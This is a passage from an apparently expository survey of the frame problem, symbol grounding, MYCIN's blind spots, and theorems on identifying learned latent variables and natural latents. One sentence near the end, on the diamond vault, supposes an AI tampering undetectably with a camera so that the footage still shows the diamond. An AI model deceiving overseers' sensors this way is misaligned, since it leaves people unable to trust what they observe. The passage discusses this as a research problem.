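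In 1991, Ray Reiter removed most of these axioms by writing one for each fluent instead of one for each pair. His "successor-state axiom" covers everything that can make the fluent true and everything that can make it false. For colour, it is:

x has colour c after action a if and only if
- a is Paint(x, c), or
- x had colour c before, and a is not Paint(x, c′) for any other colour c′.

If the action is moving a blue object to the garden, the second condition holds and the object stays blue. The 20 fluents need 20 such axioms, and each of the 10 actions needs a statement of when someone can perform it, so 30 statements replace about 200. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* describes a forerunner that Andrew Haas proposed in 1987. If a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. This single axiom implies that a robot holding an object still holds it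 after painting, walking or any other action except putting it down.

*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) notes that successor-state axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem. The inferential part remains, because a program may still have to carry each unchanged fact forward through every action in a long plan. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem more or less solved.

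Reiter's solution depends on the strong assumption that the modeller knows every possible cause of a given effect, as Lormand (1998) points out in *Frame Problem*. The colour axiom above implies that an object keeps its colour when somebody moves it into a pot of paint. Every missing arrow in a Bayesian network is an assumption of the same sort.

Other researchers preferred a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule needs a logic in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Defaults can also conflict. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at Fred. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. These defaults can't both hold, and a simple version of the logic gives no reason to prefer the story in which Fred dies to one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

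### Conditions nobody listed

A complete account of what dialling a number does still doesn't specify when dialling will work. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could defeat their telephone plan, including that the page with the number might be missing, the caller might be blind, or the person at the other end might suddenly be incapacitated. They could have added a clause for each, but they could think of as many further exceptions as they liked. This became known as the qualification problem, and Reiter's axioms don't remove it, because somebody still has to write down the conditions under which each action is possible.

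McCarthy later illustrated the problem with a puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. A listener proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't exclude one. After the puzzler excludes bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and later objects to the intended solution because the boat might leak.

One possible remedy is to use probabilities. A Bayesian network can give a call a 0.95 chance of succeeding, and the remaining 0.05 covers all seven exceptions as well as those nobody has thought of. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching probabilities to every statement and rejected the idea, partly because people seldom have the information needed to choose the numbers. Statistical learning has since greatly weakened that objection where data are plentiful.

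A single number for all exceptions is accurate only under the conditions it assumes. If a storm brings down the telephone lines, the 0.95 is wrong. Even a number that is correct on average can mislead. Suppose that calls fail 5% of the time, including the 2% of the time when the whole telephone system is down. A network with no node for the telephone system treats two calls as independent and gives a probability of 0.0025 that both fail. The real probability is about 0.021, more than eight times as high, because the unlisted exceptions include a shared cause of failure that the network has no variable for.

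### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers soon gave the term "frame problem" a wider meaning. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out without realising that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the wagon too. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The last robot, R2D1, can mark implications as irrelevant, but it is still listing the ones to ignore when its bomb explodes.

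McCarthy (1985) agreed with most of Dennett's paper but thought that this broader difficulty deserved another name, such as Drew McDermott's "prediction problem". Lormand made a similar complaint in *Framing the Frame Problem* (1991). R1D1 wastes time on the walls because it has no automatic way to assume that unaffected things persist. A program can fix that by storing "the bomb is on the wagon from now on" and revising the entry only when some event gives a reason to. The wheels pose a different problem because pulling the wagon does turn them, and R1D1 has to recognise that this effect is irrelevant to saving the battery.

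Dennett argues that perfect probabilities would not help. R1D1 might correctly assign a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to the room containing no live elephants, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before the bomb exploded.

In 1987, Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could know that it had revised all the beliefs its action affected, and compared this problem to Hamlet's difficulty in deciding when to stop thinking. Relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the important consequence is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning. Fodor also held that any belief might be relevant to any other, as in science.

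Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, reply that no computer or other physical system could meet Fodor's standard of taking all relevant evidence into account. People often discover only afterwards what was relevant. If they are right, failing to meet the standard does not count against explicit models in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the wide problem arguably arises for neural networks too.

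### Relevance in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network handles the narrow frame problem much as Reiter's axioms do. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations, so a full table of how one action changes them would have about a trillion entries. A network with a node for each fact before and after the action needs only 20 tables. Each table includes only the facts and actions that directly affect its fact, and the missing arrows replace the frame axioms.

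The arrows also solve part of Dennett's problem. To find the probability that the battery survives if R1D1 pulls the wagon, an inference routine needs only the nodes with a path of arrows to the battery's survival or to something the robot has observed. It can ignore the wheels' noise and the colour of the walls without calculating anything about them. It keeps the bomb's position if the modeller drew an arrow from it to the battery, and R1's mistake corresponds to leaving that arrow out.

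In a network that represents everything a person knows, too many nodes would remain even after this pruning. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask which smaller model a reasoner should use for a given question. They start from a full model P and look for the submodel P\* that minimises

KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers, which measures the accuracy lost by using the submodel. The second is a penalty for the computation the submodel requires. A node that can't affect the answer once the evidence is known should always be dropped, because this saves computation without losing accuracy. Other nodes may be worth dropping even though they carry some information. In one example, tomorrow's weather depends on a hidden sequence of high and low air pressure that stretches back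 indefinitely. With a penalty of 0.02 bits per node, the best submodel included at most three past states across the range of settings that Icard and Goodman plotted.

Their other main example is about Mary, who is wearing cycling gloves. She may be going cycling, in which case she probably has her bicycle with her, or she may have lost her usual gloves. In one version, each of these explanations has a prior probability of 0.5 and always leads her to wear the cycling gloves. The full model then gives a probability of 0.673 that she has her bicycle, while a submodel with no node for lost gloves gives 0.955.

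The worse model can lead to better decisions. If the reasoner guesses by drawing one random sample from the model's answer, the guess is right about 56% of the time with the full model and about 66% with the submodel. The submodel's exaggerated confidence makes the reasoner choose the likelier outcome more often. Icard and Goodman also compare their framework with experiments on people, who tend to neglect alternative causes when predicting an effect but consider them when diagnosing a cause. In their calculations, neglecting alternatives reduces accuracy much more in diagnosis than in prediction. They acknowledge that people also neglect alternatives in some cases where the resulting error is serious.

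A change of environment can make a good submodel inaccurate. If Mary loses her gloves only 1% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the full model gives 0.947 and the submodel gives 0.955, so dropping the node introduces little error. If a thief at her office then starts stealing gloves and the loss rate rises to 50%, the correct answer falls to 0.673. The submodel still gives 0.955 and has no node for recording the thefts.

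Icard and Goodman say their analysis takes a "god's eye" point of view. Calculating what a submodel loses requires the full model, and they leave open how a mind could pick the right submodel without that calculation. The framework also takes the full model's variables as given, so they have to be chosen beforehand. In some recent systems, a language model chooses them anew for each question.

### Fridgeons

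Fodor invented the "fridgeon" to show how much depends on that choice. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. If facts about fridgeons count, this trivial act changes at least as many facts as there are particles. The rule that most things stay the same when someone acts is therefore true only for a suitable list of properties, which the rule does not supply.

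The difficulty is to explain why "fridgeon" is a bad variable and "in the cupboard" is a good one. Notation isn't the obstacle, since a single short axiom can describe what the switch does to all the fridgeons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to green things before some future time t and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. In Armstrong's terms, "green" and "grue" are two extensions of the same past use, and only his requirement that extensions be natural excludes "grue".

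A Bayesian network can contain such variables too. Suppose a kitchen has a fridge and 20 objects. The fridge is on 90% of the time, and each object is in the cupboard 80% of the time, independently of everything else. The natural network has 21 nodes, no arrows and 21 probabilities. A second network replaces each object's node with one called "Matched", which is true if the object is in the cupboard while the fridge is on, or out of it while the fridge is off. No information is lost, because the state of the fridge and the value of "Matched" together determine whether each object is in the cupboard. But "Matched" has a probability of 0.8 when the fridge is on and 0.2 when it is off, so the second network needs 20 arrows and 41 probabilities to make the same predictions.

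This gives advocates of explicit models a partial answer to Fodor. A preference for sparse networks, like the one the Scientist AI proposal relies on, favours the ordinary variables here without anyone having to say what makes a property natural. However, this preference no longer helps if each object is in the cupboard exactly half the time, because "Matched" is then independent of the fridge and the two networks are equally simple. A learner could then tell them apart only by watching what happens when someone flips the switch, which changes all 20 values of "Matched" but leaves the objects where they are.

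Fridgeons are the closest link between the frame problem and splintering, but the frame problem is about what changes and what matters, while splintering is about what a symbol applies to. R1's symbols for the battery, the wagon and the bomb all referred to the right objects, and the bomb still destroyed it. Conversely, a program could predict every physical consequence of stopping a patient's heart and still be unable to determine whether the patient is dead. The success of Reiter's axioms, or of conditional independence, is therefore weak evidence that explicit models resist splintering.

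### Symbols without a world

In classical AI, the question of what a symbol applies to is known as the symbol grounding problem, a name Stevan Harnad gave it in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) recounts his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no other language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more strings, so the search never leaves the "merry-go-round" of symbols. Harnad argued that a purely symbolic program is in the same position, because its symbols mean something to the people who read them but have no meaning of their own.

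Some classical programs avoided the difficulty by working in an artificial world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, answered questions about virtual blocks and moved them on command. The word "block" was connected to blocks because Winograd had programmed both. A program that deals with real blocks lacks this advantage. Harnad proposed a hybrid in which neural networks connect the basic symbols to sensory input and a symbolic system combines those symbols. An explicit model with a concept extractor has essentially this design.

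Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a similar problem arises for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The vector for "cat" is less arbitrary than a label, because swapping it with the vector for "Tuesday" would ruin the model's predictions, whereas renaming the Animal node changes nothing. But training on text relates words only to other words, so the dictionary worry remains.

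In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They consider referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, the central one. Drawing on theories that explain meaning by a representation's causal history, they conclude that some language models have referential grounding, especially those trained further on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They do not claim that the models understand anything.

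If this is right, it weakens one argument on each side of the dispute. A deep network's unnamed representations can refer to things in the world, so grounding does not require explicit names. And connecting a Bayesian network to a camera does not guarantee that its nodes refer to what their labels suggest. But Harnad, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks whether a representation has any meaning of its own, and one that does may still stop tracking the same thing in a new environment. In Armstrong's example, the network's causal history includes only black cats and white dogs, so it connects the network's output to cats and to blackness equally well.

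### What MYCIN left out

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial blood infections and meningitis, shows how an explicit model can fail on a case outside its intended scope. It asked the doctor about symptoms, test results and suspected organisms, then applied a large set of if–then rules to recommend antibiotics. McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that, when used as intended, MYCIN did better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as experts on bacterial disease.

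McCarthy then considered what would happen if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

MYCIN's problem with cholera was a missing variable. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could compare how fast the drug works with how fast the patient is dying. The link between symbol and world was sound, since the entry for cholera bacteria referred to cholera bacteria. MYCIN also lumped together killing the organism and saving the patient under "treatment", though these differ in a case of cholera. But splitting "treatment" in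 two would not have helped without variables for the patient's condition.

MYCIN's explicit variables helped McCarthy find the fault, because he could go through the kinds of things they stood for and name what was missing. Nobody could do that by reading the weights of a neural network. But McCarthy could do it only because he already knew what doctors think about, and MYCIN's safety depended on its users having the same knowledge.

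MYCIN did detect one kind of novelty, responding to the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". One such bacterium was *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease and which researchers came to understand only after the program was finished. The cholera case produced no such warning because MYCIN already had a name for the bacterium and rules for choosing a drug to kill it.

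## Mathematical results on what data fix about a latent variable

MYCIN's designers decided what each of its symbols stood for. A program that learns its latent variables can rely only on the data and its designers' assumptions about how the data arose. Several theorems establish how far these can determine what a latent variable means.

The Animal network shows the difficulty on a small scale. A modeller supplied its five probabilities. Suppose instead that a learner starts with the same graph and the same names, but has to estimate the probabilities from records that give each animal's colour and shape and leave out its species. There are four combinations of colour and shape, and their frequencies add up to 1, so the records supply three independent numbers, too few to settle five probabilities. These two sets of tables fit the records equally well:

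| | Original tables | Alternative tables |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches Animal | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shape matches Animal | 0.99 | 0.9802 |
| Frequency of black animals with a cat's shape | 0.4901 | 0.4901 |
| Frequency of black animals with a dog's shape | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Probability that a white animal with a cat's shape is a cat | 0.5 | 0 |

In the alternative tables, "Animal" means coat colour, and more records of the same kind would never be evidence against that reading. Recording a third sign that depends on species, such as the sound the animal makes, would give seven numbers from which to work out seven probabilities. That would normally determine the tables, although the learner could still swap "cat" and "dog" throughout.

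### Rotating two hidden variables

In some models, no number of extra measurements helps. A linear factor model treats each measurement as a weighted sum of latent variables plus noise, and the weights are called loadings. Suppose the shelter rates its dogs on four scales, and a modeller explains the ratings by two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with mean 0 and variance 1:

approaches strangers = 0.8 × boldness + noise
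tolerates noise = 0.8 × boldness + noise
distance run = 0.8 × energy + noise
time spent playing = 0.8 × energy + noise

If each noise term is independent with variance 0.36, every rating has variance 1. The first two ratings have a correlation of 0.64, as do the last two, and the other correlations are zero. Now rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees:

liveliness = (boldness + energy) / √2
calm confidence = (boldness − energy) / √2

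These are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The loadings have to rotate to compensate, so the first two ratings become 0.57 × liveliness + 0.57 × calm confidence + noise, and the last two become 0.57 × liveliness − 0.57 × calm confidence + noise. The correlation between the first two ratings is still 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, and between the first and the third it is still 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. Means, variances and correlations determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models make the same predictions about every dog's ratings.

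The same holds for any angle and any number of ratings. If Λ is the matrix of loadings and Ψ is the covariance of the noise, the ratings have covariance ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. A rotation R replaces Λ with ΛR, which leaves this covariance unchanged because RRᵀ is the identity and so (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Extra ratings only add rows to Λ, so the same argument applies.

The choice of model matters when someone states a goal in terms of "the first factor". A dog with boldness 2 and energy −2 is far above average on the first factor of the original model but exactly average on the first factor of the rotated one. The models also predict different effects from interventions. Raising the first factor by one unit while holding the second fixed adds 0.8 to two ratings in the original model and 0.57 to all four in the rotated model.

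A learner that prefers sparse models, as in the Scientist AI proposal, would choose the model with boldness and energy, because half its loadings are zero. This choice is right if each real trait affects only a few of the ratings. If the underlying biology controls liveliness and calm confidence instead, the data would be the same and the learner would choose the wrong pair.

Gaussian variables are a special case. If boldness and energy were spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree rotation would turn the square into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one new variable forces the other close to zero. The rotated variables would no longer be independent, so a learner that assumed independence could reject them. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that the data identify the latents of a linear model when those latents are independent and non-Gaussian.

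### The impossibility theorem for unsupervised learning

That escape is not available when the observation model can be nonlinear, as it is in a deep network. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) considers any list z of two or more independent latent variables with a density. It proves that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the possible values of z to themselves, such that f(z) has the same distribution as z but each component of f(z) depends on every component of z, in the sense that all the partial derivatives of f are non-zero almost everywhere.

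One can build such a map by converting each latent to a Gaussian variable through its percentiles, rotating, and converting back. Take two latents spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.5, a 45-degree rotation moves both new variables from 0.5 to about 0.82. An observation model that first undoes f and then proceeds as before produces the same images with the same frequencies, so images alone don't determine whether z or f(z) generated them.

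The theorem applies when the observation model is flexible enough to absorb the inverse of f. A deep decoder, the network that turns latent values into an image, can do this, but a table filled in by hand cannot. The result is therefore a problem for any model that names its latents but learns how they connect to the data. It is not a problem for the original Animal network, because its hand-written colour table ties the node to black cats and white dogs.

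Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that the task is hopeless in practice. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to make each learned variable track one factor, such as an object's shape or position. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good runs seemed impossible to identify without labels for the true factors.

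Philosophers have a more general version of this problem. Bertrand Russell held that what we know of the external world is its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that any collection of things has relations with any given structure, provided the collection is the right size. Three dogs form a row under "is bolder than", but three pebbles also form a row under some relation. So someone who knows only that some relation puts three things in a row knows only that there are three things.

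Similarly, boldness and energy satisfy the claim that some pair of hidden variables generates the shelter's ratings in a certain way, but so does every rotation of them. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) describes another reading of Russell, on which structural knowledge is far from trivial because it covers how objects are related, though not which objects they are. But specifying a goal about cats requires knowing which objects are cats. Newman's objection no longer holds if something besides the structure picks out some of the relations, and the positive theorems all depend on an addition of this kind.

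### Labels and changing conditions

A model can also include a second observed quantity u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Suppose u is the shelter that a dog comes from. In the first shelter, boldness and energy both have variance 1. In the second, boldness has variance 4 and energy still has variance 1. Liveliness and calm confidence then each have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 in the second shelter, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If the model requires the latents to be independent within each shelter, data from the second shelter rule out the rotated pair.

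*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this type for observations of the form x = f(z) + noise. The function f can be very complicated, but it must be one-to-one and, for the strongest conclusions, smooth. Given u, the n latents must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from a standard family with k adjustable parameters. There must be at least nk + 1 values of u for which these parameters differ in enough independent ways. For two latents whose means and variances both change, this requires data from at least 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 shelters.

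Under these assumptions and with unlimited data, a model that fits perfectly recovers the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The exception is when the latents are Gaussian and only their means differ between shelters. The data then do not determine the rotation, because a round cloud of points stays round when it moves.

In a simulation with five latents and 40 conditions, the method's estimates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true values, while three methods that ignored u failed. The published paper also claimed the result for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that something similar may hold. The Animal network's colours and shapes are discrete, so this theorem does not cover them.

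*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the usual form of recovery as

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z\*π(j)) for every j

where Z\* are the true latents, Z are the learned ones, π puts them in a different order and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. A weaker form recovers only blocks of latents, such as the position of a ball without separate axes for height and width.

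The remaining freedom matters to somebody who wants to state a goal, although identifiability theory treats it as harmless. The order of the learned variables is arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't show which one is boldness. Since ψ can be a decreasing function, the learned variable may measure timidity. People can settle both questions by looking at a few dogs, but the scale is harder to settle. Suppose one training programme produces two dogs with boldness 0 and 4, and another produces two dogs with boldness 1.5 each. The first programme has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the learned variable is the square root of boldness, the second has the higher average, about 1.22 against 1. An agent that maximises the average of the learned variable would choose the wrong programme even though the theorem's guarantee holds.

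### Interventions on hidden causes

Real traits often influence each other. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latents together with the causal arrows between them, usually by comparing several environments. Suppose boldness affects energy:

energy = a × boldness + noise

and the strength a differs between shelters. Define a new variable, energy′ = energy + 0.5 × boldness. Then energy′ = (a + 0.5) × boldness + noise, which has the same graph and the same form. However many shelters the learner compares, it can't distinguish energy from energy′ if a can take any value in each of them.

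Recent theorems show that this is roughly the only ambiguity left. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) covers linear models and needs at least as many environments as latents. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) does not assume a particular mathematical form for the observation model. Both recover the full causal graph, and each latent up to mixing with its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the latent that also directly cause everything it causes. Energy has no effects in this example, so boldness counts as a surrounding parent of energy. A 2024 result also left a variable mixed with some of its effects and with other causes of those effects.

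An intervention that cuts the arrow removes the ambiguity. If keepers set the dogs' energy at random, through diet for example, energy no longer depends on boldness, but energy′ still does. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists several theorems that use interventions. One of them, by Squires and others (2023), requires one perfect intervention per latent, meaning an intervention that cuts all arrows into that latent. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a new result that recovers linear Gaussian latents up to order and scale, using environments that include a reference condition with no causal influences.

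*Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the number of latents is enough. Each intervention may affect several latents, and the learner need not know which. These environments determine the latents and the decoder up to order and scale, as well as the graph and the targets of the interventions. No method could use far fewer, because finding the graph takes about that many interventions even when every latent is observed directly. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), recovery up to order and scale is also the best possible without further assumptions about the latents.

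For advocates of explicit models, the most encouraging part of these theorems is that distribution shift helps the learner. Data from a second shelter with different dogs rule out meanings that data from the first allowed. But *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* adds that the model must restrict which causal mechanisms, and which parts of the link between latents and measurements, can change. Khemakhem and colleagues, for instance, use the same function f for every value of u. If the second shelter's dogs are bolder, the difference can help identify the latent variable. If its staff rate boldness by a different standard, or the cats in a new town have different coats, the observation model has changed and the theorem no longer applies. These results therefore assume that the failure critics of explicit models worry about most does not occur. They also assume that the true process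 belongs to the model class, and misspecified models need a separate analysis.

### Conditions absent from training

Even a learner that has identified the right latents may go wrong in new conditions. Yi and colleagues point out that two models can agree on every observed condition and disagree elsewhere, and they give an exact criterion for when this can't happen. In their framework, each condition a produces a distribution of the latents, p(c | a), and one observation model turns latents into data. The quantity

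log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

describes how condition a changes the latents compared with a reference condition a₀. If two models agree on all the observed conditions, then under the framework's assumptions some translation between their latents makes these quantities match in those conditions. The models agree on a new condition if and only if the same translation makes the quantities match there too.

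Suppose the shelter has tried a new diet and a new exercise routine, but never together. If both models assume that the log-ratio for the combination is the sum of the two separate log-ratios (apart from a constant), they have to agree about dogs that get both. They can disagree if neither model restricts the effect of the combination, however much data the shelter has on diet and exercise separately.

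A similar assumption works for images. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw each object separately and add up the results:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

where z₁ describes the first object, z₂ the second, and so on. If the true process and the learned decoder both have this form, and the learner reconstructs the training images perfectly, it recovers each object's latents up to order and an invertible transformation within each object. The objects' latents may be strongly dependent on each other. The theorem does require that the training latents fill a connected region and that the separate drawing functions are one-to-one. They also have to be sufficiently nonlinear, which excludes the rotations in the linear factor model.

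The learned decoder is then also correct for every combination of object states that each occurred in training, even if they never occurred together. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two balls at varying heights, leaving all pictures with both balls in the upper half out of the training data. An additive decoder could still draw both balls in the upper half, but an otherwise comparable non-additive decoder could not. On the missing combinations, the average rank correlation between the learned variables and the true heights was about 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for the other.

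Recovering the latents would not have been enough by itself. A decoder could draw every training picture correctly from the two true heights, yet erase one ball whenever both are in the upper half, a case absent from training. Only the restriction to sums rules out this decoder.

Because of this restriction, an additive decoder can't represent one object hiding another. The guarantee covers only new combinations of familiar values, so it doesn't extend to a ball higher than any in training. It also doesn't cover the example of black cats and white dogs. A white cat combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape, but the training animals form two separate clusters, and the guarantee requires one connected region. Only a continuous range of intermediate animals would connect them.

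### Why the reading can fail when the drawing succeeds

An explicit model of images also needs an encoder, a learned network that reverses the decoder by inferring the values of the latents from a picture. The encoder is a concept extractor if its outputs have names. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) shows that the encoder can fail on new combinations of latent values even when the decoder is perfect.

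In an extreme case, the two balls are always at the same height in training. An encoder could then measure the first ball and output its height twice, and the decoder would still draw every training picture correctly. The variable called "height of the second ball" would be tracking the first ball. Given a new picture with the balls at 0.2 and 0.9, the encoder would output 0.2 and 0.2. The decoder could draw the picture correctly from 0.2 and 0.9, but it would not receive those numbers.

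The additive form helps the decoder handle new combinations of objects because each of its parts receives the latents of only one object. The encoder, however, receives the whole picture, and ordinary training checks it only on training pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore combine the latents of objects from two different training pictures, decode them into one picture, and train the encoder to recover the latents from it. This adds a penalty equal to the average of ‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖², where f is the learned decoder, g is the encoder and z′ is a recombined set of latents. They prove that a model with an additive decoder generalises to all combinations if both this penalty and the reconstruction error are zero, under assumptions that include no overlap between objects.

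They tested the components on a widely used object-centred network, Slot Attention, with simple pictures of two shapes on a black background. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures in the table, where 1 is perfect. The scores on new combinations were:

| Version | Recovery of the true latents (R²) | Reconstruction of the picture (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
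| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the recombination penalty as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With a non-random encoder as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made almost no difference until the researchers also trained the encoder on recombined pictures. The score on familiar combinations was 0.99, which did not reveal the problem.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, explain why engineers cannot simply build the right restriction into the encoder. In the additive case, the decoder is restricted so that changing one object never alters the effect of changing another. This restriction has the same form for all latent values, including those outside the training set. The matching restriction on the encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible pictures within the space of all pixel values, and nobody knows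 that shape for pictures outside the training set.

Their experiments used realistic synthetic pictures of animals against various backgrounds. Encoders trained from scratch labelled nearly all familiar combinations correctly, but accuracy fell to between 0.002% and 7.9%, depending on the training method, when an animal appeared against a background it had never had in training. Accuracy was 53% to 65% for new combinations of animal and texture, and 96% to nearly 100% for new pairs of animals that didn't overlap, so encoders can sometimes handle new combinations without help.

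Brady and colleagues found two remedies. The first is either to invert the decoder directly, starting from the encoder's guess and adjusting the latents until the decoder reproduces the picture, or to train the encoder on recombined pictures, as Wiedemer and colleagues did. This improved accuracy without new data. The second is to start from an encoder already trained on a very large collection of images, which also led to strong results on new combinations.

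This favours explicit observation models, but only for systems that use the observation model to interpret each new picture. A system that relies on a concept extractor to read the variables off the pixels loses most of the advantage. The success of large-scale pretraining also shows that a deep network can often reach the same result with more data, though no theorem establishes when. Related theorems on reasoning shortcuts cover extractors that learn from the answers to a task.

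### Translation between two agents' variables

The theorems so far compare a learner's latents with the true ones. *Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, instead compares the latents of two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, without assuming that either has the true ones. It asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The setting has two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and two assumptions:

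- Agreement: both agents' models give the same probability distribution over X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.

By the theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because any reasonably large region is enough to determine it and distant regions are roughly independent given it.

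The proof starts from the case where X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, and so share that information. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so everything they share passes through it, and it must contain the information in Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

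The conditions can also hold approximately. If Bob's latent fails mediation by at most ε₁ bits, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. In the Animal network, colour and shape are exactly independent given the species, and each leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the species. Any latent that fully mediates between colour and shape therefore leaves at most about 0.16 of the one bit of uncertainty about Animal. This bound applies to the alternative tables at the start of this section, in which "Animal" meant coat colour, so the two meanings are nearly interchangeable in the training environment.

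They stop being interchangeable in the town where coat colour is unrelated to species. Colour there leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Animal, so redundancy fails and the bound is useless. Colour and shape now share no information, so if Bob's latent is coat colour, it still accounts for everything they have in common but carries no information about species.

Distribution shift can also break the agreement assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed on the old data, but Bob has since revised his tables for the new town and Alice has not. They now predict different frequencies of white animals with a cat's shape, so the theorem does not connect their latents in the new environment. The same problem arises between people and an AI that predicts better than they do. The theorem can still apply to the parts of the world where the agents' predictions coincide. But the proofs allow for errors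 in mediation and redundancy but not in agreement, and a small disagreement can sometimes undo the guarantee.

Natural latents do not always exist, and one that does may not be the variable people care about. In the diamond vault, every stretch of camera footage may show whether something that looks like a diamond is on its stand. Once an AI can tamper with the camera undetectably, this appearance is still redundant across the footage, but the diamond's real location is not. The theorem also proves that a translation exists but does not specify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

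They suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. Newtonian mass seems to pass this test for slow bodies, because separate experiments on the same body give the same mass and relativity makes almost exactly the same predictions as Newtonian mechanics. If we ignore the tiny difference in predictions, the theorem implies that Newtonian mass is a function of relativity's variables in those experiments. But like de Blanc's method, the theorem does not determine whether rest mass or relativistic mass is the right successor for fast bodies.

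## Experiments in which named concepts are learned from task labels

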